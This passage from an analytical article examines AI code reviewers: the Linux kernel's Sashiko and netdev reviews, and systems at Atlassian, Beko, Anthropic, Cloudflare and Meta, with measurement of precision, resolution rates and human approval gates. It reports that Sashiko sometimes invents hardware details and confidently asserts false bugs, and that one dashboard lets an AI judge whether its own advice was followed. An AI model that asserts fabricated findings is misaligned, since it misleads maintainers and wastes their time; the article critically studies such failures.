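This delay gave maintainers a chance to read the findings first, but it wasn't an approval gate, because the findings were published even if nobody had read them. Kicinski explained that the checks were for maintainers, and that at about $2 per patch the project couldn't afford to offer AI reviews to the public. A delay probably also discourages people from posting unfinished patches just to get a free review.

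King valued the reviews because they had found real problems that King couldn't test for. But the AI reviewer reported only one problem per patch, so King expected to post the series several times before the reviewer found nothing more, and each posting would cost about $44. Kicinski explained that the model investigates different things on each run and eventually runs out of tokens, so no single run covers everything. If a series needs five rounds, a 12-hour wait in each round adds two and a half days.

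Kicinski advised keeping a series under 15 patches and sending trivial patches separately, so maintainers could merge them and the author wouldn't need to post them again. King also asked whether the series could be merged while the AI reviewer was still flagging issues. Kicinski answered that the project rarely merges code with known problems, and that it hardly matters whether an AI found them.

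That answer makes the delay harder to defend. Authors who have to fix valid AI findings need to read them, and an author who sees only that a patch has failed can do nothing but wait. But faster access would probably have meant more rounds for the project to pay for, and Kicinski had never offered the system as a public service.

### Then maintainers relayed what they believed

By April, contributors were describing something closer to a real approval step. Buchwitz (2026), in *[PATCH net-next] docs* proposed that networking's documentation tell authors to look up AI findings online and fix the valid ones before a maintainer had to relay them. Fernandez Mancera replied that less experienced authors might then work on incorrect findings. As Fernandez Mancera understood it, maintainers forwarded AI output only after reading it and deciding it made sense.

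This is a description, not a rule, from a contributor who wasn't a maintainer. Fernandez Mancera didn't think networking had an official workflow. Kicinski released mostly unread reviews in January, so maintainers sometimes passed on findings without judging them, at least when an author asked.

Laurent Pinchart, another kernel developer, wanted maintainers to keep screening the AI findings. Pinchart would take it "pretty badly" if told to act on the output of a tool prone to hallucinations before a maintainer had sorted through it. This objection to compulsory work on unchecked findings doesn't really conflict with King's objection to waiting for findings that might be useful. Letting authors read the findings early, but requiring them to act only on those a maintainer endorses, would satisfy both.

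Networking has moved some way towards this, though perhaps not intentionally. By April, a second AI reviewer called Sashiko was publishing reviews of networking patches on a public website, so authors could read one set of findings without waiting for a maintainer. Later that month, a contributor asked which system was writing the AI replies on the networking list. Kicinski answered in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions* (Kharat, 2026) that networking now ran its own copy of Sashiko on Claude, while Google's copy ran on Gemini, and that the two found different things. Kicinski didn't say whether networking still delayed its own reviews.

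### How Sashiko reviews a patch

Roman Gushchin of Google announced Sashiko in March 2026. Gushchin (2026) says in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* that it reviews every patch sent to the main kernel mailing list and several other lists. Google pays for the computing, and the Linux Foundation owns the open-source code. Sashiko builds on the prompts by Mason that the networking subsystem was already using.

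The documentation in Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* lists 11 stages. In the first seven, the model reads the patch from different angles:

- the purpose of the change and any flaws in its overall design
- whether the code does what the author's description claims
- the order in which the code runs, including what happens after an error
- memory and other resources
- locking, which stops parts of the kernel from interfering with each other
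- security
- hardware, for drivers

The eighth stage merges duplicates. The ninth compares the remaining concerns with those the model has dismissed, and keeps only the ones that survive a check against the code. The tenth verifies them again and estimates their severity, and the last writes them up as a polite email with comments beside the relevant lines. Sashiko does all of this filtering without human involvement.

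At first, Sashiko published its reviews only on its website. Gushchin planned to email reviews for subsystems that asked for it, with a choice of sending them to the patch's author, to maintainers, to volunteers or to everyone in a public reply. The BPF subsystem, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel, already had a bot that emailed AI reviews, and Gushchin described the plan as similar.

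### What the 53% measures

In Gushchin's test, Sashiko found 53% of 1,000 recent kernel bugs. Gushchin chose the bugs using "Fixes:" tags, which developers add to a repair to identify the earlier change that caused the problem. The test gave Sashiko the kind of change that had introduced a bug and checked whether it found the bug. A couple of months earlier, the figure was in the low 30s, and Gushchin credits the rise to better models, better prompts and changes to the review stages.

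Human reviewers had missed all 1,000 bugs in the test, because a bug they catch never enters the kernel and never needs a "Fixes:" tag. They were bound to score zero, so it isn't fair to conclude, as the Linux Foundation's documentation does, that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above human level. Sashiko would probably miss some bugs in a test made only of those that human reviewers had caught.

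An automatic review could have reported more than half of these bugs, which had got past the existing process, before they did any harm. Gushchin notes that some of the rest, such as certain build failures and performance problems, are nearly impossible to spot by reading code. The best tool in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues did somewhat better on bugs that had escaped human review, although the code and scoring were different.

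The documentation for a version of Sashiko stored in August 2026 gives almost the same figure, 53.6%, and the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The result therefore dates from the spring, and a newer model might do better.

Slides presented at the Netdev conference show what this kind of test can leave out. They compare Sashiko's review of five networking patches with Andrea Mayer's. Sashiko's review took hours and used about $34 of tokens, while Mayer's took five weeks. One patch had precise comments that cited numbered steps in a published specification, but the code didn't implement those steps. Sashiko found one minor problem in this patch and rated it the cleanest in the series.

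### Estimates of false findings range from 10% to 90%

Nobody has measured Sashiko's false findings as carefully. Gushchin read some of the reviews and found them "rarely dead wrong" but sometimes full of nitpicks. The Linux Foundation's documentation puts the false positive rate "well within 20% range", with most of those cases in a grey zone. That estimate comes from limited manual checks, and the documentation doesn't give their number.

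Two maintainers reported opposite experiences in May. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, estimated that 80–90% of Sashiko's findings were false and useless. Guenter Roeck, who maintains the hardware monitoring code, replied that 80–90% of the findings Roeck had seen were true. Both figures were rough impressions given during an argument.

Both maintainers could be about right for their own code. Danilo Krummrich, another maintainer, found Sashiko good at reviewing C, the kernel's main language, but weaker at Rust, a newer one, and thought it sometimes failed to follow how code in the two languages fitted together. The maintainers may also have counted differently, since someone who wanted only serious bugs would count a true but trivial remark as a false alarm.

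This difference affects whether a subsystem needs an approval gate. If only 15 of 100 findings are valid, the hypothetical reviewer from the earlier precision example blocks 68 false findings and wrongly blocks one or two valid ones. If 85 are valid, the reviewer blocks 12 false findings and wrongly blocks eight or nine valid ones. A maintainer with Kozlowski's experience would want to check every finding before it was sent, while one with Roeck's might reasonably let the bot send them.

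Some correct findings go to the wrong person. Sashiko reads the code around a patch as well as the patch itself, so it can report old bugs that the patch's author had nothing to do with. *What's actually in a Sashiko review?* (Exelbierd, 2026) found that most reviews contained no such reports, but those with any often had several. These bugs are worth reporting to a maintainer, but they're a poor reason to hold up the patch.

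### Choosing who receives a review

A subsystem can use Sashiko's email settings to decide once who receives all the findings, instead of approving or rejecting each one. This doesn't make the findings more accurate, but it limits how many people read the false ones and takes no reviewer's time after setup. In June 2026, Salaün counted 41 kernel mailing lists in the settings file (*Sashiko reviews for the LSM mailing list*).

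If the bot sends its reviews only to maintainers, a human again approves comments before patch authors see them. In July, developers of the kernel's flash memory code discussed how to set up Sashiko. Walle (2026), in *Sashiko to track linux-mtd*, preferred that it reply only to the maintainers, who would check its comments and forward them, because authors might otherwise respond to useless or wrong suggestions. Kuwano also leaned towards this option. Raynal, who had raised the question, favoured replying to everyone but was open to other options.

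The drawback is that maintainers have to relay the reviews themselves. SeongJae Park, who maintains a memory-monitoring subsystem called DAMON, was already passing on Sashiko's reviews by hand when Gushchin announced the tool. Park asked for automatic emails instead. Salaün, who had repeatedly forgotten to check the website, also wanted emails for the kernel's security modules. When maintainers have to remember to visit a website, good findings can easily go unsent even though no one rejected them.

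Emailing only the author avoids that work and spares the author embarrassment, but then nobody else can point out a false finding. The author might rewrite sound code and post the new version before a maintainer knows why it changed. Krummrich wanted these private emails to ask authors to raise the findings on the list before acting on them. Gushchin agreed that it helps to have someone else check the findings, but suggested copying the list instead.

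The developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, first had Sashiko send its reviews only to the patch's author and to Theodore Tso, the maintainer. In May, the core developers discussed the results on a video call. Tso reported three complaints: some findings concerned old bugs, others concerned problems that didn't matter, and Sashiko was better at finding problems than at suggesting fixes. The developers still judged the reviews good enough to copy to the whole mailing list. Starting privately seems a sensible way to introduce a bot, because the group could judge real findings on its own code before everyone received them.

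KVM, the part of the kernel that runs virtual machines, also has the Sashiko bot email its reviews to the patch author and the mailing list. Christopherson (2026), in *[ANNOUNCE] Email reviews from Sashiko enabled for kvm@* told contributors that they didn't have to answer the bot, although a maintainer would probably ask them to fix any real flaw it found. Bonzini, another KVM maintainer, added that authors must say which changes they had made because of Sashiko, as they would for a human reviewer. Bonzini also suggested adding an explanatory comment to the code when the bot reports a false finding, because a person might misread the code in the same way.

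### Patches that go to several lists

Sending a review to only some of a patch's recipients can cause confusion. Kernel developers often send one patch to several lists and a dozen individuals. In one case, only one of the lists on a patch had asked for Sashiko's emails, so most of the patch's recipients didn't get the review. Christopherson had been answering the bot's comments before he noticed this, and he worried that someone else would report the same problems again. Gushchin replied that Sashiko could reply to everyone, but that this might cause friction with developers who strongly oppose AI.

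Roeck described the result as a "perfect lose-lose situation". People copied on hardware-monitoring patches had complained that they didn't get Sashiko's replies, and now Kozlowski was complaining about getting them. When a patch went to several lists, Sashiko combined their settings, so the most permissive list's settings effectively applied to all of them. Gushchin planned to make Sashiko identify the main list and follow its rules where possible. Tso suggested sending the review only to the author and to the lists and maintainers that had asked for it.

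Raynal's list of settings to decide on also included an "embargo", which presumably delays a review's release for a set time, as the networking subsystem did in January. Raynal was inclined not to use it, and Walle didn't know what it was.

### When authors have to answer the bot

AI comments burden patch authors less if they can ignore them. In March, Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's findings. According to *The role of LLMs in patch review*, an article from the kernel news site LWN, other maintainers objected, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes. Stoakes had already used Sashiko's reports to find bugs to fix. But he considered Sashiko noisier than Mason's prompts running on Claude, and thought it was too early to send its reviews by email.

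Morton (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, outlined a cycle in which an author posts a series, waits 24 hours, reads the AI review and perhaps posts a new version, then waits another 24 hours. Authors could then use the AI's findings to improve the series before Morton spent time on it. Until Sashiko could send email, authors often learned about its findings only because Morton nagged them.

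Another participant in the same discussion replied that authors would have to work out which findings were relevant and true, and that compulsory AI reviews wouldn't reduce stress for authors or maintainers. Pinchart raised the same objection, and it's a strong one for newcomers, who have the least experience judging findings and the most reason to fear that ignoring one will get their patch rejected. KVM's rule avoids most of the problem because a maintainer decides which findings matter once they are published. The maintainer still has to read them, but the author can start on the obvious ones without waiting.

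### What a false comment costs on a public list

If a false comment takes the author ten minutes to disprove and 60 other people spend half a minute each skimming it, it uses 40 minutes of people's time, compared with ten if only the author receives it. If the author doesn't reply, a reader who finds the comment in the archive a year later can't tell whether the author found it false or ignored it.

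The volume of email makes this worse. The first reviews that Mauro Carvalho Chehab, another maintainer, received from Sashiko came as nine separate replies to a series of 13 patches. He found that they identified some real problems, but also reported false ones and explained the patches' purpose at length. He would have preferred one short email with a summary.

Convincing false findings do the most harm. Tabba (2026), who works at Google, says in *Citation Needed* that on difficult subsystems Sashiko sometimes invents a detail of how the hardware works and confidently reports a bug based on it, which a maintainer then has to spend time disproving. Tabba argues that a finding like this does more harm than a missed bug. That seems too strong for a single comment, since a missed kernel bug can end up on a huge number of machines. But it is plausible if false findings make people ignore the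 true ones. This has happened at least once, when Kozlowski stopped reading Sashiko's emails.

Public comments have an advantage over private ones because an expert who spots a false finding can refute it once for everybody, including the patch's author, who may not have known enough to object. A true finding also lets other developers look for the same mistake in their own code. The case for sending AI reviews to the whole list is therefore much stronger when most of them are right.

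### When the bot finds nothing

Kozlowski first complained about the "Reviewed-by" tags that Sashiko had begun sending when it found no problems in a patch. Kernel developers use this tag to put their names to a review, and some subsystems require it before merging. Konstantin Ryabitsev objected that other tools use the tag to decide whom to email about the code later, and that it makes someone responsible for the change, which a bot can't be. Gushchin stopped sending the tags the same day and accepted a suggestion to use a plain message instead.

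Jani Nikula, who works on the kernel's graphics code, pointed out that a clean result is harder to judge than a list of problems. A maintainer can check a reported bug, but a statement that everything looks good doesn't show how thorough the review was. In the specification case at Netdev, for example, a maintainer who took the patch's near-perfect score as proof would have made an omission error. Parts of the graphics subsystem require at least two people to be involved in every change, and Nikula expected that rule to stay whatever the bots report.

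### Reviewing locally before submitting

Many of these arguments would matter less if authors ran the AI review themselves before posting a patch. Sashiko has a local mode that reviews changes on the author's computer without sending any email. A false finding then affects the list only if the author believes it and changes the code. An author in King's position could also fix one problem, run the review again and find the next, without posting a new version of the series each time.

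In April, Kicinski recommended that individual contributors use Mason's prompts directly. Sashiko seemed to produce better results for those who could get paid access to a model, though not always. Kicinski thought the ideal was to run Sashiko on all three major models and combine the findings, but the networking subsystem couldn't afford that.

Cost is a problem for volunteers too. Some developers, including Chehab, would rather run an open model on their own hardware than send code to a company. Gushchin said that an average Sashiko review used about 3.5 million tokens, and remembered getting at most around 100 tokens per second from open models on a laptop. At that speed, a review would take almost ten hours. Hardware and open models are improving, but for now the free service that Google funds is much more practical for most people.

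Running the review locally doesn't guarantee that the public bot will find no problems. The same model can report different problems on each run, as King discovered, and the bot may use another model. Some authors also won't bother to run the review locally. Someone in the memory-management discussion said that people already forget to run checkpatch, a simple script that looks for formatting mistakes.

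Local review also leaves authors to judge the findings alone, which some can't do. A July announcement to kernel developers, *[ANN] Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, complained about newcomers who sent patches for plausible-sounding bugs that an AI had made up, often to several subsystems at once. The newcomers had approved these findings before sending the patches, but didn't understand the code well enough to reject them. The announcement gave such patches the lowest priority and warned that maintainers might ignore them.

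## Atlassian, Beko and Anthropic: AI comments posted without a person's approval

Some kernel mailing lists let a bot send its reviews without a maintainer checking them first, and many companies run their own AI reviewers the same way. The comments go straight onto the pull request, and its author decides which ones to act on. Instead of having a person screen the comments, these companies rely on software, usually a second model that checks each finding and discards it if it seems wrong or useless.

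The precision formula for an approval gate also applies to an automated filter, so the filter improves precision only if it passes a larger share of the valid findings than of the invalid ones. It takes no reviewer time and avoids approval fatigue. But nobody normally reads the findings it discards, so a team can lose real bugs and never find out.

### How Atlassian's reviewer filters its own comments

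Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Bitbucket, which hosts code and pull requests. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (Tantithamthavorn, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the AI reviewer that Atlassian built for Bitbucket and tested with its own engineers.

When someone opens a pull request, the software collects the changed code, the pull request's title and description, and the text of any linked Jira task. It sends this to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, along with Atlassian's guidelines on what to look for in code and tests and how to word a comment. For privacy reasons, Atlassian chose not to train the model on customers' code. Claude writes candidate comments, which must pass two filters.

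One filter uses GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to reject comments that don't fit the code change. The other uses ModernBERT, an even smaller text classifier, to remove vague or trivial comments such as "Needs improvement". Atlassian trained this classifier on more than 50,000 earlier RovoDev comments, each labeled by whether it had led to a code change.

RovoDev posts the remaining comments directly on the pull request without anyone approving them. Tantithamthavorn and colleagues say that this keeps a human in the loop, but they mean that people make the final decision about whether to merge the code.

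ModernBERT learned to predict which comments authors act on, not which are true. Comments about typos probably score well because typos take seconds to fix, while comments about real flaws that the author would rather fix later probably score badly. In Castelluccio's example from Mozilla, a developer left a real division by zero for later. Such a comment would have gone into the training data as a failure. This kind of filter is good at not annoying authors, but it favors comments about problems they would fix anyway, which are not the comments a team most needs.

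Atlassian tested the filters by switching each one off and comparing RovoDev's comments with the ones people had written on 2,068 past code changes. Without ModernBERT, fewer comments matched a human one in place and meaning. Switching off the fact check made hardly any difference, which surprised the researchers, and they recommend prioritizing the cheaper ModernBERT filter. But the test can't distinguish a false comment from a true one that no person happened to make, so it's weak evidence against checking facts. RovoDev made at least one matching comment on only 7% of the pull requests.

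A team can check what its filter discards if it keeps a record. The Japanese company GA technologies does this with Kleene, an AI reviewer that developers run on their own machines before opening a pull request. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues, 2026) explains that Kleene must answer yes to three questions before it reports a problem: whether the problem could cause a fault or future maintenance work, whether it affects other people writing similar code, and whether the evidence would persuade the developer. Over 65 days, Kleene withheld 5,590 of its 13,287 candidate comments, or 42%, and recorded them all. Someone could check a random sample of those to estimate how many real problems the filter discards. The question about persuasion deserves particular attention because it can let through a false but persuasive finding or withhold a true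 one that is hard to argue for.

### What authors did with RovoDev's comments

After a month of small trials, Atlassian offered RovoDev to all its teams. In the year to June 2025, the tool reached about 2,000 repositories and posted more than 54,000 comments, roughly two per pull request.

Code authors resolved 38.7% of RovoDev's comments and 44.45% of human ones. A comment counted as resolved if the author changed the lines it referred to in the next commit and fixed the issue. The paper doesn't explain how Atlassian determined that an issue was fixed. Both rates cover only 10 to 15 July 2025, although the evaluation ran for a year. Atlassian had spent months improving the tool by then, so RovoDev's rate better reflects its performance at the end of the evaluation than its average over the year.

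The comparison with human comments is the most useful part because Atlassian measured both in the same way over the same days. It still slightly favors RovoDev, whose filter selects comments that are likely to lead to an edit. Human comments aren't filtered this way, and they include questions, explanations and design discussion that don't have to lead to one.

### Faster merges and fewer human comments

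Atlassian also reports that RovoDev shortened the time from opening a pull request to merging it by 31% and reduced the number of human comments by 36%. Both figures come from comparing pull requests with and without RovoDev comments in repositories of ordinary size, between January and July 2025:

| | With RovoDev comments | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 43,633 | 42,981 |
| Median hours from opening to merge | 14.35 | 20.73 |
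| Human comments per pull request (mean) | 2.87 | 4.45 |

Nobody assigned RovoDev's comments at random, so the pull requests in the two columns may differ in size, team or type of change. The direction of the result is a bit odd, because we would expect an AI reviewer to comment more on big, complicated changes, which usually take longer to merge.

Because of the risk of bias, the researchers also tracked the same measures weekly, from 52 weeks before the company-wide release to 24 weeks after, and used a regression to test for a drop at the release. Cycle time and human comments both fell significantly. This is better evidence because it covers all pull requests in those repositories, not only the ones RovoDev commented on. But it can't separate RovoDev's effect from that of other changes around the same time, such as wider use of AI to write code. The 31% and 36% figures don't come from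 this analysis, so claims of saving about a third based on them go further than the evidence does.

Tantithamthavorn and colleagues interpret the drop in human comments as less work for reviewers. That may be right, since a person doesn't need to report a typo that RovoDev has already reported. But the pull request's author doesn't have less to read, because two AI comments and 2.87 human ones come to about five, slightly more than the 4.45 human comments on the other pull requests. Reviewers might also have written less because they looked less carefully once an AI had been through the code, as Tufano's experiment would suggest. The study doesn't count the bugs that reached users, although that would help tell these explanations apart.

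### Beko's authors had to label every comment

The appliance maker Beko tried direct posting earlier, starting with a pilot in November 2023. Its bot used GPT-4 and the open-source tool PR-Agent. *Automated Code Review In Practice* covers three of the ten projects that adopted the bot.

The bot averaged 3.65 comments per pull request, in projects where human reviewers had averaged 0.31. In May 2024, Beko began requiring authors to label each comment before they could close a pull request. The labels were "Resolved" for suggestions they had implemented, "Won't fix" for faulty or impossible ones, and "Closed" for those they had left for some other reason. Authors marked 73.8% of 1,408 labelled comments as "Resolved" and 21.3% as "Won't fix". The resolved share for the same bot was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

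Compulsory labelling records an outcome for every comment, but an author in a hurry may click whatever closes the pull request. The study acknowledges that some developers may have chosen "Resolved" for comments they never implemented. Authors marked about 1,040 comments as resolved, yet the study found only 157 commits that followed a review comment. If that count covers every reviewed pull request, the average commit must have addressed six or seven comments for the labels to be accurate. But the count may cover only pull requests that a person had also commented on, in which case we can't conclude much from it.

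The average time to close a pull request rose from 5h 52m to 8h 20m after Beko started using the bot. It rose in two projects, from 2h 48m to 4h 38m and from 20h 22m to 30h 51m, but fell by about half in the other, from 6h 6m to 3h 7m. The study suggests that developers spent the extra time dealing with the bot's comments, which could be worthwhile if the code improved. It can't rule out other causes. For instance, much of the data comes from the summer, when many of Beko's developers were on holiday.

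Atlassian found the opposite, but the two companies measured different things. Beko reports averages, which a few pull requests left open for days can raise a lot, while Atlassian reports medians. Beko's reviewers also wrote few comments before the bot was introduced, so it had little human work to replace. The number of human comments barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.28 per pull request.

Some of Beko's developers were frustrated that the bot reviewed the code again after every fix. One said that after the initial review, its comments often became "redundant and unhelpful". A human reviewer normally remembers what the author has settled and stops raising small points near the end, and newer tools try to do the same. Anthropic, for example, suggests telling its reviewer to post only important findings after the first round, so that a one-line fix doesn't reach "round seven on style alone".

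### Why a resolution rate isn't precision

A resolution rate is the share of comments that authors acted on. Acting on a wrong comment raises the rate too, so it can differ a lot from the share of comments that are valid. A developer told Newman and colleagues about AI comments that looked reasonable but made no sense, which led people to change the code and introduce problems.

Developers also ignore correct comments. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The reviewer's precision reached 75%, but in Go, the company's main programming language, developers later changed only 26.7% of the lines it had flagged. Even if all those changes followed valid comments, developers would have ignored nearly two thirds of the valid ones. When a type of comment is usually correct but rarely leads to a change, ByteDance stops the tool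 from making it.

A little algebra shows how loose the connection is. If authors act on a share a of the valid comments and a share b of the invalid ones, then

resolution rate = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is precision. Suppose Atlassian's authors acted on 50% of valid comments and 5% of invalid ones. A resolution rate of 38.7% then implies a precision of 75%. If they were more obliging and acted on 80% of valid comments and 20% of invalid ones, the same rate implies a precision of only 31%. Atlassian didn't measure a or b, so its data are compatible with either.

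The author may also change the line without fixing the problem. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. The author first reformats the code, which changes the commented lines but not what the code does. The next version rejects −3 but still accepts zero. A later version rejects both, but then someone edits a different function and zero gets through again. A tool that looks only for changed lines would count the comment as resolved as soon as the code was reformatted.

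In Alenezi's experiment, a rule of this kind wrongly classified 72.9% of the remaining problems as resolved. This shows that the error can be large, but the experiment used small programs with artificial revision histories, so the percentage is not an estimate of how often this happens at Atlassian or Beko.

Companies also define resolution so differently that even the rates for human comments are far apart:

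| Where | What counted as acting on a comment | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian | Commented lines changed in the next commit, issue fixed | 38.7% | 44.45% |
| Beko | Author chose the label "Resolved" | 73.8% | not reported |
| Ubisoft | Author revised the same chunk of code | 74% | 73% |
| Four AI tools on GitHub | A language model judged that the author had addressed the comment | 0.9–19.2% | 60% |

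The last row comes from *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025). Human reviewers at Ubisoft probably score higher than those at Atlassian mostly because Ubisoft's measure counts a chunk revised at any point, while Atlassian's counts only changes to particular lines in the next commit. Beko's 73.8% doesn't show that its bot is better than Atlassian's either, because developers at Beko reported on themselves, under a rule that made them choose a label.

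It makes more sense to compare AI and human comments within one study. In such comparisons, RovoDev's comments did 87% as well as human ones, while those from the best of the four GitHub tools did about a third as well. Asada and colleagues warn against comparing Kleene's rates with those of pull request reviewers at all, because developers using Kleene are fixing private work that nobody else has seen.

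### Anthropic's "less than 1%"

 

Anthropic released its Code Review product in March 2026, after running it internally for months. Its agents search for bugs in parallel. The tool then verifies the findings, ranks them by severity and posts them without a person's approval. Anthropic runs it on nearly all of its own pull requests, and the share with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The tool reports issues on 84% of pull requests that change more than 1,000 lines, with 7.5 findings on average, and on 31% of those that change fewer than 50.

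The rise to 54% means that many pull requests that used to get no real feedback now get some. The lack of feedback was a problem at Anthropic, where output per engineer had grown by 200% in a year and many reviews were quick skims. But any reviewer that comments a lot would raise the 54% figure, whether or not its comments were right.

As evidence of quality, Anthropic reports that its engineers marked less than 1% of findings as incorrect. In the released product, each comment has optional thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and Anthropic counts the clicks after the merge. Anthropic doesn't say in the announcement whether its own engineers used the same buttons, or how many findings they rated.

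A finding that nobody marked may be correct, it may be wrong and ignored, or the author may never have read it. An author who believed a false finding and changed the code would not have marked it either.

If 100 of 1,000 findings are false and engineers mark one in ten of those, they mark 1% of all findings, and precision is 90%. If only 10 are false and engineers mark every one, they also mark 1%, but precision is 99%. Atlassian's engineers rarely clicked the rating buttons on RovoDev's comments, which suggests that low marking rates are normal.

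People were much harsher when they had to give a verdict. Developers at Beko marked 21.3% of comments "Won't fix", and Mozilla's reviewers published only 8% of RevMate's comments. Those tools ran on far weaker models, so much of the difference is probably real progress. Anthropic could find out how much by asking engineers to check a random sample of findings, including ones that nobody had rated.

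The product's dashboard doesn't settle the question, because it counts comments that the tool closed itself after a later run found the issue fixed. The AI reviewer is therefore judging whether its own advice was followed, and the dashboard could count it as a success when an author rewrites correct code in response to a false finding.

### Cloudflare lets its reviewer block merges

Findings from Anthropic's AI reviewer block a merge only if a team writes its own rule to make them do so. An author who thinks a finding is false can therefore ignore it. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, describes its own stricter system in *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), where a serious finding stops the merge.

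Up to seven agents review each change, each covering an area such as security, performance or documentation. They send their findings to a coordinator, which runs on a more capable model. The coordinator merges duplicates, drops nitpicks and anything it classifies as speculative or false, and reads the source code when a finding is uncertain. It then posts a single comment. The agents' instructions list what not to report, such as theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Reviews average only 1.2 findings, which Cloudflare says is deliberate.

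The coordinator approves a change that has only minor suggestions, or even a warning if there is no risk to live systems. If it finds a critical problem, it requests changes and blocks the merge.

OpenAI's formula for when a finding is worth showing gives a sense of what blocking costs. In the earlier example, checking a finding took 10 minutes, a false alarm wasted another 20, and fixing a real bug saved five hours, so the finding was worth showing if it had more than a 9% chance of being right. If a false alarm also holds up a release and costs two hours, the threshold becomes

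(10 + 120) / (300 + 120) ≈ 31%

A blocking reviewer therefore needs stronger evidence, at least for the findings that block. In return, an author can't overlook a true one.

A human reviewer at Cloudflare can override the block by commenting "break glass", and the system then approves the change whatever the AI found. Reviewers did this 288 times between 10 March and 9 April 2026, on 0.6% of 48,095 pull requests, the figure in the post that Cloudflare is proudest of.

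Most of those pull requests were probably never blocked, though, so the share of blocks that people overrode would be more informative. The post doesn't give the number of blocks. If the AI had blocked 5% of pull requests, or about 2,400, the 288 overrides would be 12% of the blocks. Some overrides also weren't responses to false findings, because engineers use the phrase for urgent fixes and when a model provider is down.

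Authors can also reply to a finding instead of using an override. If they reply "won't fix" or "acknowledged", the system treats the finding as resolved. If they reply "I disagree", the coordinator reads their reasons and either closes the thread or argues back. These replies probably settle many disputes over false findings. The post mentions no exception for critical findings, so an author could apparently dismiss a real one the same way.

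The coordinator also receives its earlier comments and their outcomes, which should prevent some of the repetition that annoyed Beko's developers. This matters because Cloudflare's system reviews each pull request 2.7 times on average.

### Meta's trial: showing AI suggestions to reviewers or authors

When an AI reviewer posts directly, the code's author and the human reviewers all see its comments. Two randomised trials at Meta suggest that this can increase the time reviewers spend. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) studies a tool that writes code changes to address human reviewers' comments, rather than looking for problems itself. The code's author can accept a change with a click.

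In the first trial, in October and November 2024, both reviewers and authors saw the suggested fixes, which appeared under the reviewers' comments. Pull requests spent 5.5% longer in review than those in a control group without AI fixes, and reviewers spent 6.7% longer looking at them. Reviewers told Meta that they felt they had to check the AI's code before accepting the pull request, although nobody had asked them to.

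Meta then collapsed the fixes for reviewers, who could still open them, but kept showing them to authors. In a new trial, review times were no longer significantly different from the control group's. Authors accepted about the same share of fixes as before, 10.5% compared with 10.7%. The reviewers' extra checking had apparently made no difference to what authors accepted, though the trials didn't measure whether the accepted fixes were good.

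Google had chosen the opposite arrangement for a similar tool. According to Maddila and colleagues, its reviewers see and approve each AI fix before it goes to the author. Google reported how often reviewers approved the fixes but not how much time this took.

Meta's result doesn't directly apply to AI findings. Software can build and test a suggested fix before anyone sees it, as Meta's software usually does, but it often can't test a claim that the code is wrong. Reviewers may also feel less responsible for a bot's finding than for a fix attached to their own comment. Still, a tool could easily copy the design by showing findings to the author and collapsing them for reviewers. Reviewers could then read the code first, as Tufano and colleagues recommend, and open the AI's findings afterwards.

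## The Claude Code team and Meta: human approval only where the risk calls for it

Atlassian let AI comments be published without human approval but still relied on people to approve merges. Anthropic's Claude Code team and Meta also let some changes merge before anyone except the author has read them, or before anyone has read them at all. People still approve the changes that look risky.

### How the Claude Code team decides who must approve

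Claude writes about 90% of Claude Code's own code, far more than the team could review line by line. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) says the team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who can be the author, without any rise in incidents or reverts (merged changes that the team has to undo). The team tracks how many people approve each pull request, how many comments they write and how long changes wait for them. If reverts or incidents rise, the team concludes that it has only moved people's time from reviewing to repairs.

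Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests on most changes and a second agent reviews them in a fresh context. Once the pull request is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel and other agents vote on each finding. A Japanese summary of the post, @IT's *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」 1日3万の変更をさばくAnthropicが明かす、差し戻し40％減のコードレビュー術*, explains that a finding becomes a comment only if enough agents agree on it. The software also drops purely stylistic remarks, and no person approves the comments.

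Each published comment blocks the merge until the author fixes the problem or closes the thread with a reason. Findings from a separate security review block it too. This is stricter than the default in Anthropic's commercial product, where findings don't block merges.

A classifier, in this case a model that reads the change and rates its risk, then decides how many people must approve it:

| Risk | Examples | People who must approve |
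|---|---|---|
| Low | Documentation, wording, internal features, additions that the team can switch off | None, if the automated reviews pass |
| Medium | Ordinary product changes, and sensitive areas such as caching and the system prompt | One |
| High | The riskiest code, and a few cases that always need two people | Two |

A second classifier can require review by another person even when the first does not. Some parts of the code always need human review, regardless of the classifiers' output. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), a developer's critique of the process, lists billing, the automatic updater and the files that configure automated tests.

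### Who deals with the false findings

Without an approval gate, the code's author has to deal with any false findings that pass the vote. A human author can close the thread with a sentence of explanation. An agent tends to act on every comment, however minor, and each fix triggers another review. So although false and trivial comments don't annoy an agent, they cause more wasted work when an agent wrote the code.

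On one internal pull request, the agents went through more than 50 rounds of review and fixes overnight. About 59% of the places the reviewer kept flagging were in code that had been there since the first round. The reviewer had been finding a few more old bugs each round, much as the kernel's AI reviewer did with Russell King's patches.

The team then changed its rules for repeat reviews. The share of internal pull requests that passed after one round of review and fixes rose from 65% to 78%, and the share that needed five or more rounds fell from 8.9% to 1.5%. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. A limit like this would by itself reduce the share that reach five rounds, so the figures show that reviews end sooner, but not that the reviewer finds more bugs in the first round.

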